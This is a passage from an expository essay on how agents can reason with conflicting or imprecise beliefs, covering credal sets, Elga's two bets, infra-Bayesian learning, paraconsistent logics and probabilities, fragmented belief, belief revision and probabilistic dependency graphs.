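| Option | Expected value if A has probability 0.5 | If 0.55 | If 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy for 0.54 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Sell for 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

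Maximin requires the agent to do nothing, because either trade could have an expected value of −0.04. E-admissibility forbids doing nothing, because each probability function in the set gives at least one trade a positive expected value, so doing nothing is never the best option. Maximality allows all three options, because no option has a higher expected value than another under every probability function in the set.

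A 1989 theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler supports maximin by deriving it from axioms on preferences. Maximin also explains a common pattern of choice that no single probability distribution can. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Under a single distribution, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. Both preferences follow from maximin if the credal set allows blue any probability from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case chance of winning is then 1/3 for red but 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" but 1/3 for "red or yellow".

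### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga objected that agents with credal sets can turn down free money. Suppose an agent's credences that a coin will land heads range from 0.1 to 0.8, and it knows it will be offered two bets on the same toss, one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both yields 5 however the coin lands.

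If heads has probability p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p and the second 25p − 10. Across the credal set, the first ranges from −5 to 12.5 and the second from −7.5 to 10. An agent that considers each bet by itself may refuse both under E-admissibility or maximality, and must refuse both under maximin. It can therefore end up with nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed 5. No agent with a single credence would refuse both, because the first bet is favourable whenever p is below 0.6 and the second whenever p is above 0.4.

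Elga originally claimed that no decision rule for credal sets could rule out refusing both bets. Others pointed out that some rules do, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One way to rule it out is to apply the rules to whole plans. Every member of the set prefers "take both" to "refuse both", so none of the three rules permits a plan to refuse both. A maximin agent that looks ahead will take both bets without binding itself to a plan. It takes the first because it foresees that it will then take the second, which turns a possible loss into a sure gain.

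Bradley and Steele, who defend imprecise credences, reply instead that a decision rule may legitimately permit the agent to refuse both bets. The encyclopedia adds that even if every decision rule failed, credal sets would not be discredited as a model of belief. Elga's argument would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. This answers his conclusion about belief, but an agent that refuses both bets still misses the 5 it would gain by taking both. For an agent that has to act, planning is the better reply, though it only works if the agent expects the second offer.

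### Learning with a set

The usual way to update a credal set is to conditionalize every member on the new evidence. This can make opinions less definite, an effect called dilation. In an example by Roger White, someone takes a fair coin and a claim X about which the agent knows nothing. They write whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and hide which side is which. Before the toss, every member of the credal set gives heads a probability of 1/2. Suppose the coin lands with "X" facing up. It has then landed heads if and only if X is true, so each member's credence in heads becomes its credence in X, and the credences in heads now range from 0 to 1. The range would be just as wide if "not-X" came up.

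The agent thus knows in advance that it will lose its definite opinion about heads whatever it sees. Yet each probability function in the set is updated correctly. A function that gives X a high probability gives heads a higher probability after the agent sees "X", and would have given it a lower one after "not-X". The effect on action is harder to accept, because a maximin agent would buy a ticket on heads for 0.40 before looking at the coin and refuse the same ticket afterwards, so free information can leave it worse off.

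An agent whose set of probabilities is too wide may also never learn anything. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an urn with two balls, one white and the other either white or red. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, shows it to the agent and puts it back, and it is white every time. After one draw, a credence of q that both balls are white becomes 2q/(1 + q). This new value runs from 0 to 1 as q does, so an agent that began with every possible credence still has every possible credence after any number of draws. Walley responded that complete ignorance is a poor starting point, and that nearly complete ignorance works much better. If the credences initially run from 0.1 to 0.9 instead, ten white draws raise the lowest to about 0.99.

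### Rational by a test the agent can run

Credal sets do not remove the computational obstacle to coherence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that conditionalizing a set of distributions is in general harder than conditionalizing a single one, so the model is less realistic in this respect. With a finite list of possible cases, natural extension is a linear program that a computer can solve quickly relative to the length of the list. But the list can be far too long for this to be practical, a problem that also arises in the general test for coherence.

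Benavoli and colleagues change the standard of rationality instead. They start from the observation that both tasks, finding a sure loss and extending prices to new bets, come down to checking whether some bet can ever lose. They consider bets whose payoff is a polynomial in several unknown real numbers. For these, checking whether the payoff is ever negative is NP-hard in general. But some polynomials are sums of squares, such as

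1/4 − x(1 − x) = (x − 1/2)²,

and a sum of squares can never be negative. A computer can test whether a polynomial has this form in polynomial time. The relaxed theory therefore requires the agent to accept every bet that passes this test and to reject every bet that is certain to lose and whose reverse passes it. The other rules stay as they were, so an agent that accepts two bets must still accept their sum.

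The gap between the two standards comes from polynomials that are always positive but are not sums of squares. One is

f = 1 + x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − x²y²,

which never falls below 26/27. An agent that takes the other side of this bet, −f, loses at least 26/27 whatever x and y are. It violates the full standard but not its own, because its test cannot certify that f is positive. Benavoli and colleagues construct a valuation that passes all of the agent's checks and yet gives f an expected value of −31. No ordinary distribution yields this valuation, and writing it as one would require negative probabilities. In the full theory negative probabilities are a sign of incoherence, whereas here they result from the limits on the agent's computation.

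If the agent's initial bets avoid sure loss by the full standard, the approximation never sets a buying price for a further bet above the price that full natural extension would give. The agent may therefore miss good purchases, but it won't overpay. However, the agent may be unable to verify that its initial bets meet the full standard, and if they don't, a bookmaker with a better test could exploit the agent.

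Sums of squares are only one possible test. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, apply the same approach with a different polynomial-time certificate. *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)* (2019) derives quantum theory from another test, and presents the requirement of efficient computation as the only axiom that separates quantum theory from classical probability.

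### Infra-Bayesianism

Guarantees for Bayesian learning usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. An agent in the physical world cannot have such a hypothesis, since the world is far more complex than the agent and contains the agent itself. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, replaces exact hypotheses with partial ones. Each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set over its possible outcomes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can describe how objects move with ordinary probabilities, but how people behave only with a set of distributions. The robot's hypothesis is true if the environment always stays within the set. Within that limit, the environment may do anything, including react to the robot's earlier actions.

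The value V of a hypothesis is the maximin value: the best expected reward that any single action guarantees under it. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so it has to learn. Its regret after T rounds is

T × V\* − the expected total reward,

where V\* is the value of the true hypothesis. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward approaches V\* or exceeds it. Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and an agent with low regret on all of them does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. A hypothesis that permits almost anything is easy to make true but guarantees very little.

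Infra-Bayesianism also has its own update rule. Ordinary conditionalization discards the cases that the evidence rules out. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps, for each member of the set, the value that the agent's plan would have earned in those cases. In White's coin example, suppose the agent planned to buy the ticket on heads for 0.40 whichever side came up, and "X" has come up. For a member with credence q in X, the plan earns an expected 0.5q − 0.2 from the case that happened and 0.3 − 0.5q from the one that didn't, for a total of 0.1 whatever the value of q. If the agent now refuses the ticket, only 0.3 − 0.5q remains, which is −0.2 in the worst case. The agent therefore buys the ticket, and dilation no longer reverses its decision.

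Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices. In one experiment, the agent chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, choosing the better arm also carried some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but none to whether the world was risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as that of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent that thought only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of about 610. But when 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that expected this.

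Theoretical work has concentrated on how fast such agents can learn. Appel and Kosoy characterized the classes of partial hypotheses for which regret can grow as T to a power below 1, but did not address how much computation the learner needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time learner for one class, in which the reward is linear and each hypothesis consists of linear constraints on the average outcome. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible, picks the action with the best worst case within that region, and enlarges the region when the results fall far enough outside it. Kosoy and Pathak's own version had a regret of about T^(2/3). The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to about √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

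This class, in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each fill a ball, seems close to the limit of what is feasible. If the outcomes instead fill a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), the problem becomes NP-hard. The difficulty is in planning, so even an agent that knew the true hypothesis could not in general find the best worst-case action quickly. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which planning is easy but learning is hard. So although an agent with partial hypotheses does not have to model the whole world, its computations can still be intractable.

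### Predictions that are sets

An agent's predictions can also be sets. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy studies a learner that may predict several labels at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out, so the learner cannot succeed by listing every label. For any class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is, up to logarithmic factors, either constant, proportional to √N, or N.

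Sets are also useful when a prediction affects what it predicts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks a prediction system how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct, so a system that reported one of them would determine the startup's chance of success. Heitzig's system instead reports the smallest set containing exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on the set or any part of it. If the answer must be an interval, then under a mild assumption about how readers react, it runs from the probability without any prediction to the self-fulfilling value that repeated announcements would lead to. For example, if the startup's chance without a prediction were 0.5, and announcing 0.5 lowered it, the answer would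 be the interval from 0.1 to 0.5. This leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, so Heitzig also defines a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value.

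## Logics that contain a contradiction, and beliefs kept in separate parts

Classical logic allows any conclusion to be drawn from contradictory beliefs, so, like credal sets, it gives an agent no useful guidance when its beliefs conflict. Logicians have responded by weakening the rules of inference so that a contradiction about one subject doesn't imply arbitrary conclusions about others. Some philosophers instead keep the classical rules but deny that an agent applies them to all of its beliefs at once.

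The following database, which someone might compile from several people's reports, shows how these proposals differ:

- p: the bridge is open.
- not-p: the bridge is not open.
- If p then q: if the bridge is open, the bus is running.
- r: the museum closes at six.

In classical logic, these entries imply every claim, including that the museum does not close at six. A person who read the list would be unsure about the bridge, and perhaps about the bus, but would still try to reach the museum before six.

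### True, false, both or neither

In the 1970s the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for this situation in *How a Computer Should Think*, using ideas from Michael Dunn's 1966 dissertation. Belnap imagined a computer that takes in reports from several sources, not all of them reliable. For each claim, it records separately whether any source has called it true and whether any source has called it false. A claim can therefore have the mark "true", the mark "false", both marks or neither. Three rules extend the marks to compound claims:

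- Not-A has the mark "true" when A has the mark "false", and the mark "false" when A has the mark "true".
- "A and B" has the mark "true" when both parts do, and the mark "false" when at least one part does.
- "A or B" has the mark "true" when at least one part does, and the mark "false" when both parts do.

A conclusion follows from some premises if it is marked "true" in every case where all the premises are marked "true". It doesn't matter whether the premises are also marked "false".

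In the database, p, the claim about the bridge, is marked both "true" and "false", so "p and not-p" follows. The claim about the museum's closing time, r, is marked only "true", so r follows but not-r does not. The contradiction about the bridge therefore doesn't affect what follows about the museum's closing time.

The bus is more of a problem. In classical logic, "if p then q" is equivalent to "not-p or q". Since p has the mark "false", not-p has the mark "true", and so does "not-p or q", whatever marks q has. All four entries can have the mark "true" while q has only the mark "false", or no mark at all, so q does not follow from them.

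Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (1979) uses the same rules but requires every claim to have at least one mark. It gives the same results for r, not-r and q. However, "q or not-q" follows in Priest's logic but not in Belnap and Dunn's, where the sources may have given no information about q. Priest believes that some contradictions are true, such as the one produced by the sentence "This sentence is not true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) points out that an agent can use the logic without accepting this, since the marks can stand for what the agent accepts rather than what is true.

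Some later proposals keep Belnap's set-up but change the sources or the values. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues use a language model as the source, so "both" means that the model affirms and also denies a claim. In *How a computer might think* (2026), Basu adds a fifth value for claims that cannot be known. Computers that report to one another may also need more values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values*, if one computer tells a server that a claim is only true and another tells it that the same claim is both true and false, none of the four values expresses what the server has been told.

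### The lost inference

No small repair would let these logics derive q. The classical proof of explosion derives "A or B" from A, and then derives B from "A or B" and not-A. Belnap and Dunn's logic and Priest's logic both keep the first step and give up the second. Inferring q from p and "not-p or q" is an instance of the second step, so any logic that keeps the first step and reads the conditional as "not-p or q" must either lose this inference or accept explosion.

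The inference also fails when the database is consistent. Even if someone deletes not-p, the entries p and "if p then q" do not imply q, because both logics allow p to be both true and false. The entries imply at most "either q, or both p and not-p". Ordinary planning consists largely of inferring q from such entries, so an agent that used only these rules could hardly plan. This is the main objection to using either logic to guide agents.

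One reply is to add a different conditional. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) uses an extension of Belnap and Dunn's logic in which p and "if p then q" always imply q. In that logic, the database implies that the bus is running. This seems too permissive, since the only support for q is a claim that the sources both assert and deny. Also, not-q and "if p then q" no longer imply not-p.

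Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, treat every claim as consistent until it turns out not to be. Given p and "if p then q", an agent concludes q on the condition that p is not contradictory. If it then finds not-p in the database, it withdraws q. If the database also contains r and "if r then s", the agent can still conclude s, because nothing contradicts r. This is close to what a sensible person would do, but the conclusions are provisional even if no new information arrives. Suppose the database also contains "if s then not-r". The agent first derives s, then uses s to derive not-r, which contradicts r, so it must withdraw s. There may be no general procedure that confirms, after finitely many steps, that a conclusion will survive.

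Newton da Costa and his successors in Brazil added a symbol to the language instead. In their logics of formal inconsistency, °A means that A is consistent. A and not-A together do not imply everything, but A, not-A and °A do. If the database contains °r, the agent can infer s from r and "if r then s" without having to retract it later. Adding °p, however, would make the database imply everything. These logics do not specify which claims should get the symbol, and an agent that could always tell would not have the problem in the first place. Borja Macías and colleagues suggest reading °A as an unwillingness to change one's mind about A. A mathematician may accept °A for an unproved conjecture, knowing that it is either true or false but not both, and that a proof would settle it permanently.

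Of these replies, default consistency seems the most useful to an agent that doesn't know where its contradictions are. It restores ordinary inference except near a known conflict, and the agent doesn't have to certify anything in advance.

### Probabilities that need not sum to 1

The logics so far treat p and not-p as equally well supported, whereas the agent in the running example leans slightly towards A. Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020), in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts*, define probabilities over Belnap and Dunn's logic by three axioms:

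1. Every claim has a probability from 0 to 1.
2. If A implies B in Belnap and Dunn's logic, then B is at least as probable as A.
3. P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Classical probabilities satisfy all three, but nothing here requires the probabilities of A and not-A to add up to 1. With 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A, the third axiom gives

P(A and not-A) + P(A or not-A) = 1.1.

The second term cannot exceed 1, so the first, which is the probability that A is both true and false, must be at least 0.1. That probability can be at most 0.5, because "A and not-A" cannot be more probable than not-A. Three possible divisions of the total follow.

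| Both | True only | False only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

All three agents have credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. The agent in the first row has evidence on every possibility and a little conflict, while the agent in the last row has a great deal of both conflict and ignorance. Telling them apart also requires knowing each agent's credence in "A and not-A".

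These numbers are easiest to understand as frequencies. Childers, Majer and Milne (2021), in *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery*, consider laboratories that sometimes report a result, sometimes its opposite, sometimes neither and, when the equipment malfunctions, both. If 60 of 100 trials produce a report of A and 50 produce a report of not-A, at least 10 produced both. The agent then has ordinary probabilities about what the reports contain. Klein and colleagues likewise put a classical probability distribution over states, and only the states can contain contradictions.

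Borja Macías and colleagues add the symbol ° to this framework and ask how probable it is that A is reliable. In the running example, this probability is at most 0.9, because a reliable claim cannot be both true and false. An agent certain that A was reliable could not have credences of 0.6 and 0.5.

Dunn had proposed a four-part probability in 2010, but he calculated the probability of "A and B" from those of A and B alone. For claims without gaps or conflicts, this amounts to multiplying the two, which makes every claim independent of every other, so learning one never changes the agent's credence in another. Klein and colleagues drop that assumption, so they can describe learning. Suppose the agent learns that A has the mark "true". It discards the states where A lacks this mark and rescales the rest. Its credence in A becomes 1, but its credence in not-A becomes the probability of "both"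 divided by 0.6, which is anywhere from 1/6 to 5/6. Its credence in not-A falls to 0 only if it learns that A is true and not also false.

Klein and colleagues also give rules for combining two sources. The previous section treated the agent's numbers as the opinions of two advisers, one with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A and the other with 0.5 in each. Apart from averaging them, the agent can do the following:

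| Rule | Credence in A | Credence in not-A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credulous: take the higher number for each | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Cautious: take the lower number for each | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Optimist: higher for A, lower for not-A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pessimist: lower for A, higher for not-A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pessimist rule might suit someone testing a new drug who worries more about approving a dangerous drug than about rejecting a harmless one. The credulous rule produces the numbers in the running example, so an agent could arrive at them by believing each adviser's most confident statement. However, the rule can't be applied to all claims at once. Both advisers give "A and not-A" a probability of 0, so the rule would also give it 0, but the axioms require at least 0.1. Klein and colleagues therefore set the probability of the contradiction as close to the advisers' figures as the axioms allow, which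 here is 0.1.

### Bets on claims that may be both true and false

Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, gave a general proof of the Dutch book theorem that also covers paraconsistent logics. Robert Williams extended the argument from accuracy to these logics in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012). On either approach, rational credences are weighted averages of the possible assignments of truth values.

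Suppose a ticket on a claim pays 1 if the claim is marked "true" and 0 otherwise. In classical logic, the tickets on A and not-A can pay (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the weighted averages of these payoffs form the line of coherent pairs. Priest's logic adds (1, 1), for the case where A is both true and false, which turns the line into a triangle containing every pair that sums to 1 or more. The agent's 0.6 and 0.5 in the running example lie inside the triangle, but 0.4 and 0.5 would not. Belnap and Dunn's logic also adds (0, 0), and the weighted averages then fill the whole square.

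The bookmaker who sells the agent tickets on A and on not-A for a total of 1.10 no longer has a sure profit, since the agent gains 0.90 if A is both true and false. Childers and colleagues prove that betting prices which break their axioms still expose an agent to a Dutch book. For example, someone who would pay more for a ticket on "A and B" than for one on A remains exploitable. But no pair of credences in a claim and its negation counts as a fault, so 0.9 and 0.9 are as acceptable as 0.6 and 0.5.

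The protection also depends on how the bets pay out. If one ticket pays when some source has reported that the bridge is open and another pays when some source has reported that it is closed, both can pay. If the tickets instead pay according to whether the bridge is open or closed, only one can pay, and an agent that buys both for a total of 1.10 still loses 0.10. *Nonclassical probability, convex hulls and Dutch books* (2022) raises a more basic doubt about whether the usual bets and Dutch books make sense outside classical logic.

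There is also no agreed rule for acting on contradictory evidence. Suppose the agent must decide what to pay for a ticket on whether the bridge is in fact open. It could use just the probability that A is "true only", which is 0.5 in the first row of the table of possible divisions and 0.1 in the last. It could split the probability of "both" and "neither" evenly between A and not-A, which gives 0.55 in every row. Or it could use an interval, buying at the probability of "true only" and selling at 1 minus the probability of "false only". These prices are 0.5 and 0.6 in the first row, the same as for the merged credal set of the previous section, and 0.1 and 1 in the last. The axioms do not favour any of these rules. *Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams 2013) includes a decision theory in the style of Richard Jeffrey, but any such theory needs a value for outcomes in which a claim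 is both true and false, and it is hard to say what that value should be.

An agent can also keep its incoherent credences and change how it evaluates bets. Pruss has a rule of this kind that avoids all Dutch books if the credences satisfy certain axioms. Under this rule, the agent values a set of bets by its credence that the whole set will pay at least a given amount. An agent that is certain of "A or not-A" values the tickets on A and not-A together at exactly 1, because they are certain to pay 1. If it has already bought the ticket on A for 0.60, the ticket on not-A adds only 0.40 to the value of what it holds, so the agent will not pay 0.50 for that ticket.

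### Reasoning from consistent subsets

A database can also remain useful under classical logic if the agent never reasons from all of it together. In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed reasoning from maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent selections from the database that would become inconsistent if anyone added another entry. The bridge database has two:

- p, "if p then q", and r
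- not-p, "if p then q", and r

The claim r follows from both subsets, while q follows only from the one that contains p. A cautious agent accepts only what follows from every subset, so it accepts r but not q. A bold agent accepts whatever follows from at least one subset, as Rescher and Manor suggested. It accepts r, q, p and not-p, but not "p and not-p", because no single subset implies it. The table below compares these rules with the logics above.

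| Claim | Classical | Belnap–Dunn | Logic of Paradox | Every subset | Some subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| not-r | yes | no | no | no | no |
| q | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| p and not-p | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| q or not-q | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The cautious rule gives the most sensible answers here, but they depend on how the information is divided into entries. If "p and r" were one entry instead of two, the subset containing not-p would have to leave out that whole entry, and r would no longer follow from every subset. The number of subsets can also grow very quickly, since a database with n unrelated contradictions like the one about the bridge has 2ⁿ such subsets.

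Both rules do badly when a conflict involves many beliefs. Someone who has written a long, carefully researched book believes each of its claims but also believes that at least one is false, because no long book is free of errors. Dropping any one of these beliefs makes the rest consistent. If the author drops one of the book's claims, the remaining beliefs imply that it is false. The cautious rule therefore leaves the author with none of the book's claims, and the bold rule lets the author accept each claim and also its negation. Credences handle this case better, since someone can coherently have a credence of 0.99 in each of several hundred claims and a low credence that all of them are true.

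Scientists have sometimes had to split their reasoning into parts that are each consistent but exchange information. In Leibniz's calculus, an infinitely small quantity dx had to be nonzero in one step of a calculation and zero in another. To find the slope of x², one divides (x + dx)² − x² by dx, which requires dx to be nonzero, and gets 2x + dx. Setting dx to zero then gives the correct answer, 2x. Bryson Brown and Priest describe such reasoning as "chunk and permeate". The chunk in which dx is nonzero passes the result 2x + dx to the chunk in which dx is zero, but not the claim that dx is nonzero, so neither chunk contains a contradiction.

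### Fragmented belief

David Lewis applied a similar idea to people in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), using his own beliefs about Princeton. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. According to Lewis, these beliefs belonged to overlapping fragments. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the street and railway were parallel. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and he never used all of them at once. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and railway both ran northeast–southwest.

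Lewis held that something is true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to one of the fragments. This has the same form as the bold rule for consistent subsets, but fragments come from how the person stores and uses information, whereas a logician finds the subsets by testing every combination of beliefs for consistency. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker described deduction as bringing together information from separate belief states, which can be difficult even for someone who already has every piece.

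Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo turned this into a decision theory in *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022). They represent an agent by a family of credence functions, each linked to a kind of choice, and the agent maximizes expected utility using the function linked to the choice it faces. So what someone knows can depend on the task. An English speaker can immediately confirm that "dreamt" ends in "mt", but may be unable to name a word with that ending when asked.

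This model fits the agent from the first section whose credences are 0.6 and 0.4 in one setting and 0.5 and 0.5 in the other. The agent acts sensibly each time it buys a ticket, but a bookmaker can gain 0.10 from it, though only by selling it one ticket in each setting.

A fragmented agent can also fail to combine what it knows. If p is in one fragment and "if p then q" only in another, the agent will not conclude q in either. Johnston (2022) recounts in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* that the philosopher Tamar Gendler once borrowed money from a friend because she had forgotten her wallet, and then looked for the wallet to put the money in. Gutsche, in *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, describes someone who pays 10 euros a month for a subscription that halves all prices, spends 100 euros a year on purchases, and believes that the subscription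 saves money. The discount saves this person 100 euros a year, but the subscription costs 120.

Elga and Rayo do not excuse every such failure. They require an agent to have access to the obvious consequences of whatever it is attending to, and they treat a shift of attention as an action with its own expected utility. The subscriber should do the sum if the money it might save outweighs the effort, though rationality doesn't require working out every consequence of every belief.

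Andy Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can be useful even to an agent with unlimited processing power. If perception automatically makes an agent believe things the agent hasn't checked, some of those beliefs will be wrong. Keeping them in a separate fragment prevents the errors from affecting everything else the agent does.

Johnston, by contrast, argues that it is generally better to draw on an inconsistent belief state than to use only a consistent part of it. She gives the case of a smoker who has resolved to quit for the fourth time. The smoker has good evidence that they will fail again, but also a different kind of reason to expect success, because the outcome depends on what they decide. If they considered only the evidence, they might lose any sense of being in control, and if they considered only the resolution, they would be overconfident. Using one consistent part of their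 beliefs at a time therefore leaves out something relevant to the decision.

### Can fragments excuse anything?

A theory that lets an agent have different beliefs for different choices can fit almost any behaviour, and it would rule out nothing if it allowed a new fragment of beliefs for every choice. For example, if an agent buys a ticket on A for 0.60 on Monday and sells one for 0.40 on Tuesday, we can assign it one fragment for Mondays and another for Tuesdays.

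A fragmentation theory must specify in advance which situations call on the same fragment, or it makes no predictions. If Lewis had one fragment for walking around the town and another for taking the train, he should have given consistent directions on every walk, and his mistake should have become apparent when a question involved both the street and the railway. An agent whose answers vary as much within a setting as between settings is erratic rather than fragmented in this sense. The same test applies to a language model that gives different answers in different chats.

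A correct description of someone's fragments doesn't show that the person is rational. Johnston cites Donald Davidson's example of Carlos, who has good evidence that he will fail his driving test and believes that he will. Because this thought is painful, he also believes that he will pass. The two beliefs may well be in separate fragments, but they are separate because he is avoiding the evidence. A fragmentation theory therefore also needs an account of when keeping information apart is reasonable. Elga and Rayo's comparison of the benefits and drawbacks of attention provides part of one, but Carlos's division would also count as reasonable under it if he gained enough comfort from the division.

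### Revising beliefs that are already inconsistent

The standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, represents an agent's beliefs as a set that contains all their logical consequences. To revise by a new claim, the agent first gives up enough beliefs to make the rest consistent with the claim and then adds it. This works only if the original beliefs are consistent. In classical logic every claim follows from an inconsistent database, so all inconsistent databases produce the same set. If r was an entry in the database and not-r wasn't, the set doesn't show this. After a revision, the agent would have no more reason to keep r than not-r.

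One remedy is to use a paraconsistent logic. Borja Macías and colleagues describe a version of AGM for logics of formal inconsistency in which an agent can accept both p and not-p and later give up either. But if the agent accepts both p and °p, it can never give up p, and adding not-p makes it believe everything.

Another remedy is to store only the agent's explicit beliefs and model separately what the agent can infer from them. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) describe a believer as a machine with two functions. ASK returns "yes" or "no" for a sentence, and the agent believes whatever gets a "yes". TELL gives the machine a new sentence, which it may or may not come to believe. Gutsche gives each agent a list of explicit beliefs and its own rules of inference, and these rules may be too weak to reveal a contradiction in the list.

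Her example concerns Alice and Bob, who classify restaurants. Alice finds a certain restaurant cheap and thinks that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She also believes that Bob finds cheap whatever she finds cheap, and that whatever Bob calls cheap is expensive by her standards. These beliefs contradict one another. But Alice only asks how she would classify the restaurant, or how Bob would. She concludes from the first question that it is not expensive, and from the second that Bob finds it cheap. She never translates Bob's verdict back into her own terms, so she does not notice the conflict.

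An agent like this can sometimes repair a contradiction without noticing it. Suppose the agent with the bridge database learns that the bus is not running. This conflicts with p and "if p then q", so it must give up one of them. Giving up p also removes the contradiction between p and not-p, but giving up the conditional leaves it in place. Gutsche cites experiments in which artificial agents with different classifications revised their beliefs about each other's terms whenever communication failed. When the set-up ensured that each agent eventually used all of these beliefs, the agents always reached a fully consistent state. Gutsche leaves open under what general conditions agents with limited powers of inference will reach such a state.

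## Graphs that record conflicting probabilities and reduce the conflict

A credal set cannot represent credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. Paraconsistent probabilities can, but they don't determine how to reconcile the two numbers or what to pay for a ticket on A. A probabilistic dependency graph (PDG) provides a way to determine both. It records conflicting probability claims, measures how badly they conflict, and identifies the distribution that fits them best.

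Richardson and Halpern (2020), in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, introduced the idea with the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar district. She is 95% sure that the law there bans guns. After talking to some locals, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it bans things called floomps. She then suspects that "floomp" is another word for gun, and concludes that the law treats the two alike with probability 0.92. The last two opinions imply that the probability of a gun ban is 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164, which conflicts with her original 0.95. She could change her numbers at once to make them consistent. But if the conflict came from confusing two definitions of "gun", she would have discarded her original opinions needlessly. It may be better to note the conflict and look up the law. Richardson (2024), in *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency*,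 argues more generally that we have a lot to gain from representing an inconsistency and need not always resolve it immediately.

### Variables, arrows and weights

A PDG has the following parts:

- variables, each with a list of possible values;
- arrows, each with a table that gives probabilities for the variable at its head, for every value of the variable at its tail (an arrow without a tail just gives probabilities for its head);
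- two weights for each arrow: β, for how much the modeller trusts the table, and α, for how much they trust the structural claim that the head depends on the tail in this way.

Bayesian networks are the best-known graphs for representing probabilities. Each variable has a single table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A Bayesian network therefore always represents exactly one distribution and cannot record a second, conflicting set of probabilities for the same variable.

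Richardson and Halpern show the difference between a Bayesian network and a probabilistic dependency graph (PDG) with an example in which a person's risk of cancer depends on whether they smoke and whether they breathe second-hand smoke. Suppose the modeller reads a study in which 10% of people who use tanning beds get cancer, compared with 1% of those who don't. To add this to the Bayesian network, the modeller must rebuild the table for cancer and make assumptions about how tanning beds interact with smoking. In a PDG, the modeller adds a variable for tanning beds and an arrow from it to cancer. If the modeller's mother says the figures are 15% and 2%, a second arrow between the same two variables can record those as well.

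The running example needs one variable, with the values A and not-A, and two arrows without tails. The first arrow gives A a probability of 0.6. The second arrow represents the credence of 0.5 in not-A, so it gives A a probability of 0.5.

### Scoring the conflict

To compare a distribution μ with a claim p, Richardson and Halpern use relative entropy:

D(μ ‖ p) = the sum, over all values x, of μ(x) × log(μ(x) / p(x)).

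This is zero when μ and p are the same and positive otherwise. It is also the average extra message length when a code is designed for probabilities p but the outcomes follow μ. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The observational incompatibility of μ with a PDG is a weighted sum with one term for each arrow:

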